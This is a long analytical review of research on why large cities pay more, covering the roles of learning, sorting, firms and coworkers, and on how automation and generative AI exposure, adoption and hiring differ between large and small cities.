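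Here σ_c is what city c immediately adds to any worker's pay, and μ_i is everything about worker i that stays constant, such as innate ability. The worker's past experience in city j is e_ij, and the value of a year of it, δ_jc, can depend on both where the worker gained it and where they now use it.

Earlier studies left out the separate experience terms. When they compared the same people before and after a move, the measured advantage of large cities fell sharply, and economists usually attributed the fall to sorting. De la Roca and Puga showed that learning could produce the same fall.

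In a simple example, two cities have equally able workers over ten years. The large city raises pay by 5 per cent at once and by another 1 per cent for each year worked there. Comparing average pay in the two cities over the ten years gives an advantage of 10.5 per cent. If some workers move after year five, those who move to the large city appear to gain 8 per cent, because their later pay includes the value of what they learn there. Those who leave it appear to lose only 3 per cent, because they keep what they learned. With equal numbers moving each way, the estimate based on movers is 5.5 per cent, about half the first figure. The difference could be mistaken for evidence that abler people choose the large city, even though all the workers in the example are equally able.

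### Lasting gains from experience in Spain

De la Roca and Puga applied the full equation to 157,113 Spanish men who worked in 76 urban areas between 2004 and 2009, using job histories dating back as far as 1980. They measured a city's size by the number of people living within 10 kilometres of its average resident. Each elasticity in the table is the percentage by which pay is higher in a city that is one per cent larger.

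| Estimate | Elasticity | Extra pay in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Similar workers in different cities | 0.0455 | 3.2% |
| Same worker before and after a move | 0.0241 | 1.7% |
| Immediate gain, with learning separated out | 0.0223 | 1.6% |
| Immediate gain plus 7.7 years of local experience | 0.0510 | 3.6% |

The last elasticity is about as high as the first, so learning can account for the whole drop between the first two rows. The estimates imply that a man starting work in Madrid earned 9 per cent more at first than a similar man in Santiago de Compostela, a median-sized city, and 36 per cent more after ten years. If he moved to Santiago after five years, he lost roughly the initial gain but kept an advantage of 14.5 per cent.

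People might move just after a bad year or only when they have an unusually good offer, and either would distort the comparison. De la Roca and Puga found no dip in pay before moves. Experience in the largest cities was also worth about as much to men who never moved as to those who did. Women gained less than half as much from city size as men did, with an elasticity of 0.0229.

Sorting by occupation was strong, however. Jobs in the top skill category, which require at least a bachelor's or engineering degree, made up 10.9 per cent of employment in Madrid and Barcelona but 3.5 per cent outside the five largest cities. De la Roca and Puga found little further sorting by ability within broad occupational groups. Engineers make up a larger share of workers in Madrid than in Santiago, but Madrid's engineers were not noticeably more able when they started. Because the equation holds occupation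 constant, the Spanish results explain why an engineer earns more in Madrid but not why so many engineers work there.

### Swedish migration and self-reinforcing growth

*Urban scaling and the regional divide* reports that people who moved to larger labour markets in Sweden between 1990 and 2012 had 1.78 more years of education than those who stayed behind, and 0.74 more than those already living at the destination. Each move therefore tended to lower average education at the origin and raise it at the destination.

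The study's three researchers made two estimates of how much of the extra wages in large cities remains once such differences are removed. They used records of 1.29 million fully employed Swedish-born men. Men's total wages had a scaling exponent of 1.082, so the excess to explain is 0.082.

The lower estimate comes from comparing men with the same education, work experience and score on the cognitive test that conscripts take, and allowing for whether each had a creative job. This left an elasticity of 0.028, or 34 per cent of the excess. Allowing for creative jobs may remove too much, because a large city may itself give a person the chance of such a job.

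For the higher estimate, the researchers followed men who moved to a larger area and compared their pay with what they could have expected if they had stayed at home. Movers to Stockholm earned about 30 per cent more after one year and 37 per cent more after ten. Across 100 pairs of places, the gain rose with the difference in population at a rate of 0.050, or 61 per cent of the excess. This figure is probably too high, because the people who gain most from a large city are the most likely to move there. It is also not strictly comparable with a scaling exponent, because the researchers used the logarithm of the difference between two populations, whereas an exponent depends on the ratio of the populations.

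They conclude that social interaction in cities explains about half of the scaling of wages and that the make-up of the population explains the rest. That split depends on how one treats employment. The calculation counts the part of the excess that comes from higher employment, 0.035, as a difference between people, though the researchers say it may partly be an effect of city life. For pay per worker alone, the excess is 0.047. The lower estimate is 60 per cent of that figure and the higher estimate slightly exceeds it, which is much closer to the Spanish result.

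Even so, the finding weakens the theory of growth proposed by Bettencourt and colleagues, in which a city's size raises its output per head and the surplus pays for further growth. With an exponent of 1.082, a city twice as large has 5.8 per cent higher wages per head. If only half of that excess comes from size, doubling a city's population would raise wages per head by 2.9 per cent. Under the theory, larger cities would still grow faster, but by a smaller margin.

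The other half depends on talented people moving in from elsewhere. In a summary published by Linköping University, the researchers write that big cities "feed on their hinterlands to sustain growth". This process can reinforce itself for a while, since a city full of skilled workers attracts more of them. But a country's cities can't all gain from it at once, and it slows when smaller places run out of young graduates.

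### Moving out of automatable jobs

Pay only indirectly shows whether a machine could replace someone. In *Reducing automation risk through career mobility*, Czaller, Eriksson and Lengyel instead gave each Swedish occupation a version of Frey and Osborne's automation score and followed workers as they changed jobs. Their data cover a tenth of the Swedish workforce, about 500,000 people, from 2005 to 2013.

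For each year, Czaller and colleagues recorded whether a worker moved to an occupation with a lower score, to one with a higher score, or did neither. They then compared the odds of each outcome in the three metropolitan areas of Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö with the odds elsewhere. They left out the years in which people moved between types of region, because they wanted to measure progress after arrival. Someone who moves to Stockholm to take a safer job gains once, from the kinds of job Stockholm has. They also compared each worker only with the same worker at other times, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as ability.

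Working in a metropolitan area raised the odds of moving to a lower-risk occupation by 19.5 per cent but had no significant effect on moves to higher-risk occupations. Workers in small regions moved to a lower-risk occupation in about 5.1 per cent of years, and the higher odds would raise that to about 6 per cent. If every year were independent, the chance of at least one such move over ten years would rise from about 41 to 46 per cent.

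Many of these moves barely change the risk score. The most common move in metropolitan areas, from associate nurse to nurse or midwife, lowers it by 0.001. Czaller and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for changes in risk of at least ten percentage points. Compared with small regions, metropolitan areas raised the odds of a large fall in risk by 20.6 per cent and reduced the odds of a large rise by 11.1 per cent.

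They attribute the effect mainly to moves between firms. Compared with working in a small region, working in a metropolitan area raised the odds of finding a lower-risk job by 35 per cent at another firm and by 20 per cent at the same firm. This explanation is plausible because large labour markets offer more employers, but the evidence that the two effects differ is weak. The reported z-score for the difference is 1.91, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, although the paper gives one below 0.001. For large falls in risk, the two effects were nearly equal, at 23 per cent for moves between firms and 20 per cent for moves within a firm.

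The next table shows how much working in a metropolitan area rather than a small region raised different groups' odds of moving to a lower-risk occupation.

| Group | Increase in odds |
|---|---|
| Men | 44% |
| Women | 28% |
| Born in Sweden | 36% |
| Immigrants | 19% (not significant) |
| With a college degree | 42% |
| Without a college degree | 18% |

Czaller and colleagues conclude that the benefit goes mostly to native, high-skilled and male workers. Judging by the standard errors, only the difference by education is statistically significant, and only barely. Workers without degrees also gained in that their odds of moving to a higher-risk occupation were 12 per cent lower in metropolitan areas, while graduates' odds were no lower.

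These estimates come from the 12 per cent of workers who changed type of region at least once, because someone who always works in Stockholm provides no comparison with anywhere else. They were on average five years younger than other workers and more likely to have degrees. In the job records, workers moved to higher-risk occupations in about 19 per cent of years, three times as often as to lower-risk ones, even though low-risk jobs were a growing share of Swedish employment. New entrants to the workforce may explain this discrepancy, but so may errors in the occupation codes.

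A more basic limit is that workers can move to safer jobs only if those jobs are vacant. Metropolitan areas have more low-risk jobs, and they accounted for 65 per cent of the growth in such jobs during the period. This advantage also affects every job change after the year of arrival, so leaving out that year does not remove it. The study therefore shows that large cities help people leave jobs that Frey and Osborne considered automatable, but not whether those people became more skilled or just had more vacancies to choose from.

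### Firms and coworkers in France

If people learn more in large cities, they might learn from the city in general or from particular colleagues. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that where a trade is concentrated, knowledge of it is "as it were in the air". *There's Nothing in the Air* (Adenbaum, Babalievsky and Jungerman, 2025) tests Marshall's idea with French records that identify each worker's employer and colleagues.

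They took about 15 million private-sector workers in 304 commuting zones and related each worker's hourly pay in 2015 to the same worker's pay in 2014:

w₂₀₁₅ = ν w₂₀₁₄ + ψ_c + error

The term ψ_c is how much more pay rose in city c than elsewhere for people who started on the same wage. The researchers estimated how ψ_c varied with population, with and without controlling for each worker's firm and coworkers. The table shows their estimates as the extra rise in hourly pay, in euro cents, for each doubling of population.

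| Controls | All workers | Workers who stayed in the same job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Firm | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Coworkers | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Firm and coworkers | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Together, the two controls removed 79 per cent of the faster wage growth in large cities. Among people who stayed in the same job, the remaining difference in wage growth was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It was 93 per cent smaller than the difference for the same group before the controls, and 94 per cent smaller than the difference for all workers before the controls.

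Job changes explain part of the difference between the two columns. Each doubling of population raised the share of people who changed workplace or broad occupation in a year by about two percentage points. That fits the Swedish finding about moves between firms, though Adenbaum and colleagues note that two other studies found little evidence that people change jobs faster in larger cities.

How much of the city effect the controls remove depends on how coworkers' pay is measured. Adenbaum and colleagues preferred to measure how far each person's pay was below that of better-paid coworkers and above that of worse-paid ones. Controlling for this reduced the city effect by 73 per cent, while controlling for standard summaries of pay within the firm, such as its average and spread, reduced it by 42.5 per cent. People whose pay was further below their coworkers' had larger rises. They may have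 been learning from those coworkers, but they may also have been climbing a seniority scale or recovering from an unusually bad year.

### Why the Spanish and French findings differ

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they hold different things constant. De la Roca and Puga did not control for firms or coworkers. If a young analyst in Madrid joins a well-run bank and learns from experienced colleagues, their method counts the gain as the value of experience in Madrid. The French method attributes such a gain to the firm and the coworkers, and then tests whether Paris adds anything more.

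Both findings can be right. For example, pay might grow 3 percentage points a year faster in a large city, with 2 points due to better colleagues, half a point to better firms and half a point to faster job changes. A study that did not control for these factors would find the full 3-point difference, while one that controlled for all of them would find none. Adenbaum and colleagues say their results do not necessarily conflict with evidence that cities raise wages.

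The studies also cover different lengths of time. The French estimates use pay in two consecutive years, so they cannot show whether workers keep their gains after leaving a large city. The Spanish histories show that the gains lasted. This counts against the idea that large cities simply contain firms that pay more, since workers would lose that advantage when they left the firm but would keep skills learned from colleagues. However, the Spanish study cannot rule out that former employees of well-known Madrid firms found better jobs elsewhere because of the name on their CVs.

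The French results cast most doubt on the idea that people gain skill just by living among many others. An engineer who moves to Paris but works in a weak firm with inexperienced colleagues would probably not see wages grow much faster than in a small town.

### A small group of high earners

All these estimates are averages, which a few people can pull up. In *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities*, Arvidsson, Lovsjö and Keuschnigg (2023) studied six measures of networks, productivity and innovation in Sweden, Russia and the United States. On average, the top tenth of people or firms accounted for half of a city's total, and their share was higher in larger cities.

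Removing the top tenth from every city cut the superlinear part of scaling by 31 per cent for Swedish wages and by 60 per cent for company revenue per employee. When the researchers compared the typical person or firm in each city instead of the average one, scaling fell by between 36 and 80 per cent, depending on the measure. These calculations show where the advantage of large cities lies, but not what causes it.

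One study followed 1.4 million Swedish earners from age 30 to 40. For those in the middle of their city's pay range at 30, wages grew at almost the same rate in large and small cities. For those in the top tenth, wages grew faster in large cities. By age 40, the top group's pay had an elasticity of 0.089 with respect to city size. The study calculated that this would have been 0.060 if their pay had grown at the same rate as that of middle earners with similar degrees.

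Migration widened the difference. Top earners in small cities were more than twice as likely to leave by age 40 as those in large cities (19 per cent compared with 9), and most went to the largest cities. Counting them where they ended up raised the elasticity from 0.089 to 0.119. Sorting therefore added to the effect of learning, because the people who gained most from large cities were also the most likely to move there.

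The typical worker seems to have fared differently in Sweden than in Spain, where the estimated gains were substantial even for men of below-average ability. After ten years, Madrid's advantage over Santiago was 39 per cent for a man at the 75th percentile of ability and 33 per cent for one at the 25th. The methods differ, however. Arvidsson and colleagues grouped people by their pay at 30, when some had already gained from years in a large city. Spain's two dominant cities may also offer more than Sweden's larger cities do on average.

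*A universal scaling law of intra-urban inequality* covers more than 11,000 cities and reports that economic inequality tends to rise with population, as do inequalities in heat exposure and access to green space. For heat and green space, however, population explained only 4 per cent of the variation in inequality.

### Sorting as a channel for automation

Sorting, the movement of skilled workers to large cities, does not count against the claim that these cities have more skilled workers than smaller ones, because engineers who move to a city add to its total no matter who trained them. Whether sorting counts against the claim that automation is widening this gap depends on why the workers moved.

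In a hypothetical example, a large and a small city have 1,000 workers each, of whom 300 and 200 have high-skill jobs. New software makes engineers more productive in the large city and eliminates clerical jobs there. Fifty engineers move in from the small city, and 50 former clerks move the other way. The high-skill shares are now 35 and 15 per cent, so the gap has doubled from 10 to 20 percentage points. Because no worker's skills have changed, researchers using worker histories would correctly attribute the whole change to sorting, even though none of these people would have moved without the software.

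In several of the economic models, cheaper machines change which city suits a skilled person best. A researcher who removes the effect of sorting to isolate the effect of cities themselves may therefore remove the effect of automation too. Similarly, if cheaper IT has mainly benefited large firms in dense cities, as Eckert and colleagues argue, holding firm differences constant, as the French study does, would hide part of automation's effect on pay.

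Sorting would undermine the widening claim if the same people would have moved without automation, because of universities, restaurants or the wish to live near other graduates. To test this, researchers would have to check whether more skilled people moved to large cities when or where firms automated more. None of these worker studies measures the machines or software that firms bought. The Swedish migration records start in 1990, after computers had begun to spread, so they include no earlier period for comparison. Beaudry and colleagues did measure PC use, but their evidence was mixed.

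From 1990 to 2012, Sweden's largest labour markets gained residents through migration from the rest of the country, while areas with fewer than 100,000 people lost them. Such migration can make large places grow faster than small ones even if the national population does not change. It would support the growth claim only if automation had caused part of it, but higher pay, university places and the decline of rural industries could also have produced the same pattern.

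## Exposure scores and early data on generative AI

The Swedish migration records, like almost all the evidence so far, come from years when machines mainly replaced routine work. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images and program code, can also do non-routine cognitive work such as legal drafting, data analysis and software development. Large cities have more of that work than small ones, so they have the most to gain or lose, depending on whether the systems make the people who do it more productive or replace them.

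A city's exposure score is the same in both cases. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 jobs in a large city and 200 of 1,000 in a small one are high-skill, and that only these jobs are exposed to AI.

| | Large city | Small city | Gap in high-skill share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 jobs, 30.0% high-skill | 1,000 jobs, 20.0% high-skill | 10.0 points |
| Firms cut a tenth of high-skill jobs | 970 jobs, 27.8% | 980 jobs, 18.4% | 9.5 points |
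| Firms add a tenth to high-skill jobs | 1,030 jobs, 32.0% | 1,020 jobs, 21.6% | 10.5 points |

The large city is more exposed in both cases, but it shrinks relative to the small city in one and outgrows it in the other, so we cannot use exposure scores to determine which case applies.

### How the ranking of cities reversed

New ratings of what machines can do have reversed the older ranking of cities. Using ratings from 2013, Frank and colleagues found that San Jose had the lowest expected impact from automation and Las Vegas one of the highest. Brookings' *The Geography of Generative AI’s Workforce Impacts*, from February 2025, estimates that 43 per cent of workers in San Jose could have at least half of their tasks affected by generative AI, compared with 31 per cent in Las Vegas.

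The reversal also appears between two rankings that Brookings published at about the same time. They described different technologies, so both could have been right. As the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) points out, a 2019 Brookings study of automation expected rural areas to suffer most, because they had more routine work. The other ranking was based on the work of Michael Webb, who had used AI patents and official job descriptions to find which occupations AI might affect. It showed that larger and denser places were already more exposed to AI.

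The most recent scores for US cities, published in August 2026, cover 386 metropolitan areas and come from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site. The scores build on a September 2025 report that rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how much generative AI could change the way people perform them. A sector's exposure is the share of its skills that AI could perform alone or with a person's involvement. Like Frank and colleagues' expected impact, a metropolitan area's score is a weighted average, but the weights are each sector's share of local job adverts over the 12 months to May 2026.

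Scores range from about 40 to 60, with an average of 44. San Jose has the highest (59), followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). Huntsville in Alabama ranks tenth with about 49, and the 376 areas below it score between 40 and 49. The five lowest, including Gettysburg in Pennsylvania, are small places with many job adverts in manufacturing, health care and retail. Size is only part of the explanation, since Huntsville, a centre of aerospace research, scores about the same as New York, and Lexington Park in Maryland, the site of a naval air station, scores about the same as Los Angeles.

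Because these scores are based on adverts, changes in them over time can be misleading. Suppose 30 of a city's 100 adverts are for software jobs with an exposure of 80 per cent, and the other 70 are for jobs with an exposure of 40 per cent. The city's score is 52. If AI then leads firms to withdraw half of the software adverts, the score falls to 47, even though AI has had more effect on the city.

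The skill ratings are also becoming outdated. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. New ratings would probably widen the differences between cities more than change their ranking. In the same example, raising the exposure of software jobs from 80 to 95 per cent would add 4.5 points to the city's score, but only about half a point to the score of a city where software makes up 3 per cent of adverts.

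### Where exposed workers live

Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure*, published on 3 June 2026, ranks counties instead of metropolitan areas, by the share of workers whose roles AI could handle. According to Bove's *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (2026), the most exposed include Manhattan, counties in the Bay Area, and King County, which contains Seattle. Of the top 100, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, although the party won fewer than a fifth of all US counties.

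The Brookings researchers attribute this to "occupational sorting", since Democrats tend to govern urban areas, where office work makes up more of the economy. The voting figure is therefore indirect evidence that exposure is mostly urban. Each county has equal weight in that figure, whether it has 50,000 people or several million, so it does not show how many exposed workers live in large cities.

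OECD figures make the comparison more directly. In 2024 the organisation reported that generative AI exposed about 32 per cent of urban workers and 21 per cent of rural ones. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cite these figures in a June 2026 paper that tries to compare AI with older forms of automation. They score each region's exposure to automation from its industries and its exposure to AI from its occupations. They then estimate

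Y = β₁ Auto + β₂ AI + β₃ (Auto × Urban) + β₄ (AI × Urban) + other factors

Y is a region's employment rate or the logarithm of its average wage, and Urban is 1 for urban regions and 0 for rural ones. The effect of automation is therefore β₁ in rural regions and β₁ + β₃ in urban ones. The paper tests four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Main estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automation lowers employment and wages | Rural employment −0.210; rural wages −0.080 | Supported |
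| Automation does more harm in rural regions | Employment −0.210 rural, −0.130 urban; no significant difference for wages | Supported for employment only |
| AI exposure is higher in urban regions | 0.605 urban, 0.448 rural | Supported |
| AI has different effects from automation | Wages +0.195 for AI, −0.080 for automation | Supported |

The first two rows imply that a typical difference in automation exposure between regions (0.15) goes with an employment rate about 3 percentage points lower in rural regions and 2 points lower in urban ones.

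Tran and colleagues describe their panel of 120 regions over six years as an "illustrative calibration" and name no country or survey behind it, so their results are not evidence about a real country, even though the abstract presents the numbers as estimates. The table shows what their method could find, and the OECD figures support the third hypothesis better than their own do. They also cite an IMF working paper by Huang (2024), which uses real US data and suggests the opposite about AI. Between 2010 and 2021, the employment-to-population ratio fell more in commuting zones with higher AI exposure, and the losses were concentrated in manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill jobs. Almost all of that period came before generative AI was in wide use.

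### Exposure and pay within Beijing

For *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), He, Zhao and colleagues collected almost 5 million job adverts from 2018 to 2024 and matched each to one of 1,605 standard occupations. In June 2025 they asked five language models, including versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to classify each occupation as having no exposure, exposure to a language model alone, exposure to a model combined with other software, or exposure to a model that also handles images or sound. Each model answered five times, and the average became the occupation's score.

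Exposure was highest in the central districts for technology, finance and business services, and these clusters grew stronger over the period. Exposure also rose after 2023 in a new administrative centre outside the core. It stayed low in the outer suburbs, so AI-exposed work was not spreading evenly across the city.

To test for an effect on pay, He and colleagues compared 1,383 neighbourhoods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

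ln W_it = β (exposure_i × after_t) + neighbourhood, year and other effects

W_it is the average monthly pay in adverts for neighbourhood i in year t, exposure_i is the neighbourhood's exposure in 2018, and after_t is 1 in 2023 and 2024. The estimate of β was −0.151, so advertised pay was about 14 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been where exposure was one standard deviation higher. The estimate allows for China's crackdown on technology firms, the recovery from the pandemic and the property slump. When the researchers shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods 500 times, only two shuffles gave a more extreme result.

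The timing is less convincing. Advertised pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The estimated penalty was 17.5 per cent in 2023, which would be a very fast response to a new technology. It fell to about 10 per cent in 2024 and was no longer statistically significant. A second method, which predicted each neighbourhood's exposure from its industries in 2018, gave a larger estimate but failed a test of whether pay had followed similar trends beforehand.

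He and colleagues found that after 2021, skilled jobs made up a growing share of adverts in the most exposed neighbourhoods while the pay offered for them fell, a pattern they call a "high-skill trap". They suggest that AI lets less qualified people do work that once needed a specialist, and that too many graduates now compete for the work that remains. In their data, exposure was associated with higher pay where education requirements were low and with lower pay where they were highest. But the same regression also implies that a neighbourhood with 1 per cent more residents would offer about half the pay, which is implausible. When they tested both explanations around the release of ChatGPT, neither result was significant.

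Job adverts list the pay offered to new staff, not what existing staff earn, and a comparison within Beijing cannot show how the city is changing relative to smaller ones. If the same pattern held between cities, large cities could gain a larger share of skilled jobs while their pay advantage shrank. Eckert and colleagues found the reverse in US business services, where the pay gap widened while the jobs spread out slightly.

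### Where people use AI

Data on use can show whether exposed places have adopted generative AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of working-age people in each US county who actively use AI tools. It relies on anonymised Microsoft records, mostly from desktop and laptop computers, of the use of services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

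| Type of county | Share of working-age people using AI |
|---|---|
| Metropolitan | 32.9% |
| Outside metropolitan areas, urban population of 5,000 to 49,999 | 21.8% |
| Rural | 16.2% |

The differences are large, but population did not explain use among the 35 largest metropolitan areas. Washington ranked first, and Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta were also high, while many older industrial areas were low. According to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026), the highest figure was almost 40 per cent. Use was higher in counties with more professional services, information, finance and health care, even after the researchers allowed for income, age and type of county.

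Students account for some of the pattern. Of the 15 counties with the highest use, 13 were in the top 5 per cent for the share of residents aged 18 to 24. The figures include students who draft essays with a chatbot as well as lawyers who draft contracts with one, so they do not measure workplace automation.

Small counties have too few Microsoft users for a reliable count, so a statistical model fills in their figures using neighbouring counties, age structure and county type. The estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, comes almost entirely from these other sources. The average gap between metropolitan and rural counties is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one rural county. Misra and colleagues knew of no independent county data to check their results against.

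In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that use of its Claude model had become noticeably more even across US states since its previous report, though states with more computer and mathematical professionals still used it more. State figures cannot show whether use spread to small cities or only to the largest city in each state. The data also age quickly, and the next report, Anthropic (2026), covers a single week in February. By September, Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, was arguing in *NYC Is Not Ready for the AI That's Already Here* (Levine, 2026) that few people or organisations used the most advanced agent features of current systems, which he saw as a reason to expect much more disruption even if AI stopped improving.

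### Hiring and employment

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from national data. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab used payroll records up to June 2026 to follow workers aged 22 to 25. Sellers (2026) reports in *The U.S. metros where AI could reshape work the most, ranked* that this group's employment in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones.

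These occupations make up a larger share of employment in large cities, so large cities should have lost more of these jobs, but the difference may be small. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations hold 4 per cent of jobs in a large city and 2 per cent in a small one. A 19 per cent shortfall amounts to about 0.8 per cent of all jobs in the large city and 0.4 per cent in the small one. Ordinary differences in growth between cities could easily hide a gap of 0.4 percentage points.

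Job postings by city suggest the same thing. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the level of postings was "somewhat lower overall" in highly exposed metropolitan areas. Axios' *San Francisco's job market slows amid tech layoffs* (2025), which also uses Indeed's data, reports that postings in San Francisco fell by 37 per cent between February 2020 and October 2025, the sharpest fall of any major US city. Postings held up better in smaller places, especially those that rely on health care.

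AI is only one possible reason. The economist Enrico Moretti told Axios that technology companies had expanded too quickly and were now correcting. The figure also includes the effects of the pandemic and remote work, because it is measured from February 2020. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* shows that postings in Indiana had dropped since 2022 by 41 per cent in exposed occupations and by 35 per cent in unexposed ones, so much of such a fall can be unrelated to exposure. Postings in exposed occupations fell by only about 9 per cent relative to those in unexposed ones, and that relative decline seems to have begun before ChatGPT's release.

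More recent figures suggest a recovery. In May 2026, Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, said that demand was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI (Fortune, 2026). Software development postings were 14 per cent higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, and more than 47 per cent of them mentioned AI. Hiring could still be low after such a rise. If postings had previously halved, they would still be 43 per cent below their old level. The new jobs may also go to experienced developers, which would fit the payroll evidence on young workers.

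Some technology hiring has moved away from the usual centres. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the ten largest technology employers accounted for less than 2 per cent of job postings in Columbus, Jackson and Reno in mid-2025, but more than 10 per cent about a year later. The increase came from data centres, which need land and power more than a large pool of specialists. These jobs bring AI investment to smaller cities, but they are not evidence that software engineering or research is moving there.

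### The case that AI will strengthen large cities

Lu Ming, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, expects AI to draw more people to large cities by changing which jobs exist. In *AI时代的新型城镇化与政府的角色* (Sina Finance, 2026), an essay on urbanisation and the role of government in the AI era, Lu argues that machines take over tasks that people can codify and standardise. Manufacturing has the most of these tasks, and Chinese factory employment has been falling since about 2015. Service workers are harder to replace because they do many different tasks, each infrequently, and deal with other people. Employment therefore shifts towards services, which depend on dense markets and face-to-face contact, and people follow the jobs to the coast, to large cities and to city centres.

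Lu's forecast supports the growth claim more than the widening claim. Lu counts programming and technical analysis among the work most at risk and considers negotiation, coordination and emotional communication safer. A large city could then grow by adding carers, hosts and organisers while its share of engineers fell. The forecast also depends on higher productivity raising incomes, so that people buy more services. Lu accepts that incomes and spending will fall instead if AI destroys far more jobs than it creates.

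As evidence, Lu cites Chinese censuses from 2010 and 2020. Harbin, for example, lost population over the decade, but its centre grew. This shows a strong tendency to concentrate, though it predates generative AI. The more recent Beijing study found that exposed work stayed in the centre after 2022, which fits Lu's forecast better than it fits the idea that distance no longer matters.

The urbanist Richard Florida, who coined the term "creative class" in 2002, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. According to *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* (Gioino, 2026), he divides work into manual, cognitive and social kinds. In his view, AI automates the first two and makes social and entrepreneurial skills, which cluster in big cities, more valuable. He therefore sees New York and San Francisco becoming "more important, not less", with AI companies based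 in San Francisco and their products used in New York.

Creative employment is a difficult test for this view. Film and sound recording, broadcasting and publishing together lost about 189,000 US jobs from 2022, and film and sound recording alone shrank by 27 per cent in the four years to August 2026. The 2023 strikes by writers and actors account for part of the decline. Florida doubts some of the estimates and expects certain kinds of creative work to become more valuable. Performing arts and spectator sports, which gather people in one place, gained about 67,000 jobs over the same four years. This gain supports Florida's emphasis on contact between people, but some of it may be a late recovery from the pandemic, and it equalled only about a third of the losses.

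Others expect large cities to gain because their specialists will get the most out of AI. In Marginal Revolution's *How will AI affect cities and travel?* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts a stronger "superstar effect" in cities with a speciality, such as high-frequency trading in Chicago. Mark Muro of Brookings told Route Fifty (*‘Not your parents’ automation’*, 2025) that AI is "much more urban" than earlier automation and, if it raises productivity, will add to the lead of the most prosperous places. Morgan Frank, who led the 2018 study that found small cities more at risk from automation, also expects generative AI to benefit city workers, according to a parliamentary record on openparliament.ca, because cities have better internet access and more of the people who build and use these tools. The higher use of AI in metropolitan counties and the growth in software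 postings that mention AI both support this view.

### The case that AI will weaken large cities

Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy make the opposite forecast in a 2024 paper, *Could Savannah be the Next San Jose?* Levy also co-wrote the 2003 study of routine tasks with Autor and Murnane. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Jayakumar's *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America* (2024), language models will affect highly educated coastal cities most. Abrahams and Levy examine how people and places adjusted to the decline of US manufacturing after 1980, and apply those patterns to graduates. They predict that displaced graduates will move to smaller, less exposed cities such as Rochester, New York. Skilled work would then spread out, and large cities would lose residents as well as jobs.

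Graduates may find it easier than factory workers did to change occupation without moving, which weakens the comparison with manufacturing. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million highly exposed US workers are in jobs whose holders generally have a high capacity to manage such a change. If large cities offer more alternative jobs, as the Swedish study of job changes suggests, many of those workers might stay there.

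Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, has projected job losses as well as exposure. Its *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from March 2026, estimates that AI will eliminate about 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs within two to five years. San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco and Seattle are among the places that would lose the largest shares of their jobs, as are small university towns such as Ithaca, which Frank and colleagues had ranked among the safest places. New York would lose the most jobs, more than 600,000, mainly because it has so many. The risk is therefore more closely tied to the kind of work than to the size of the city.

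The projection ranges from 2.7 to 19.5 million jobs, depending on how fast firms adopt AI. It leaves out new jobs by design, so it can estimate which places face the largest losses but not which will end up with fewer jobs overall. The researchers assume that the more AI helps people do a job, the fewer of them employers will need. The payroll figures for young workers and the lower level of job postings in exposed cities support that assumption. The growth in software postings counts against it, at least for workers who know how to use AI.

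A separate argument is that AI could make expertise available anywhere. Knowledge is part of what large cities sell, and Goff's essay on cities and AI considers what happens when software provides it too. Goff acknowledges that most urban economists now believe technology tends to concentrate activity, despite earlier predictions that railways, telegraphs and the internet would make cities obsolete. AI could differ from those technologies because it supplies some of the expertise itself instead of connecting people to an expert elsewhere. In Gomez-Lievano and colleagues' model, specialised work would spread out if AI supplied expertise in this way.

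The more even use of Claude across US states is consistent with this. So is the Beijing finding that exposure was associated with higher pay in jobs with low education requirements, though this evidence is weak. But people in small places have to use AI to benefit from its expertise, and Misra and colleagues estimate that only about one in six working-age people in rural US counties does.
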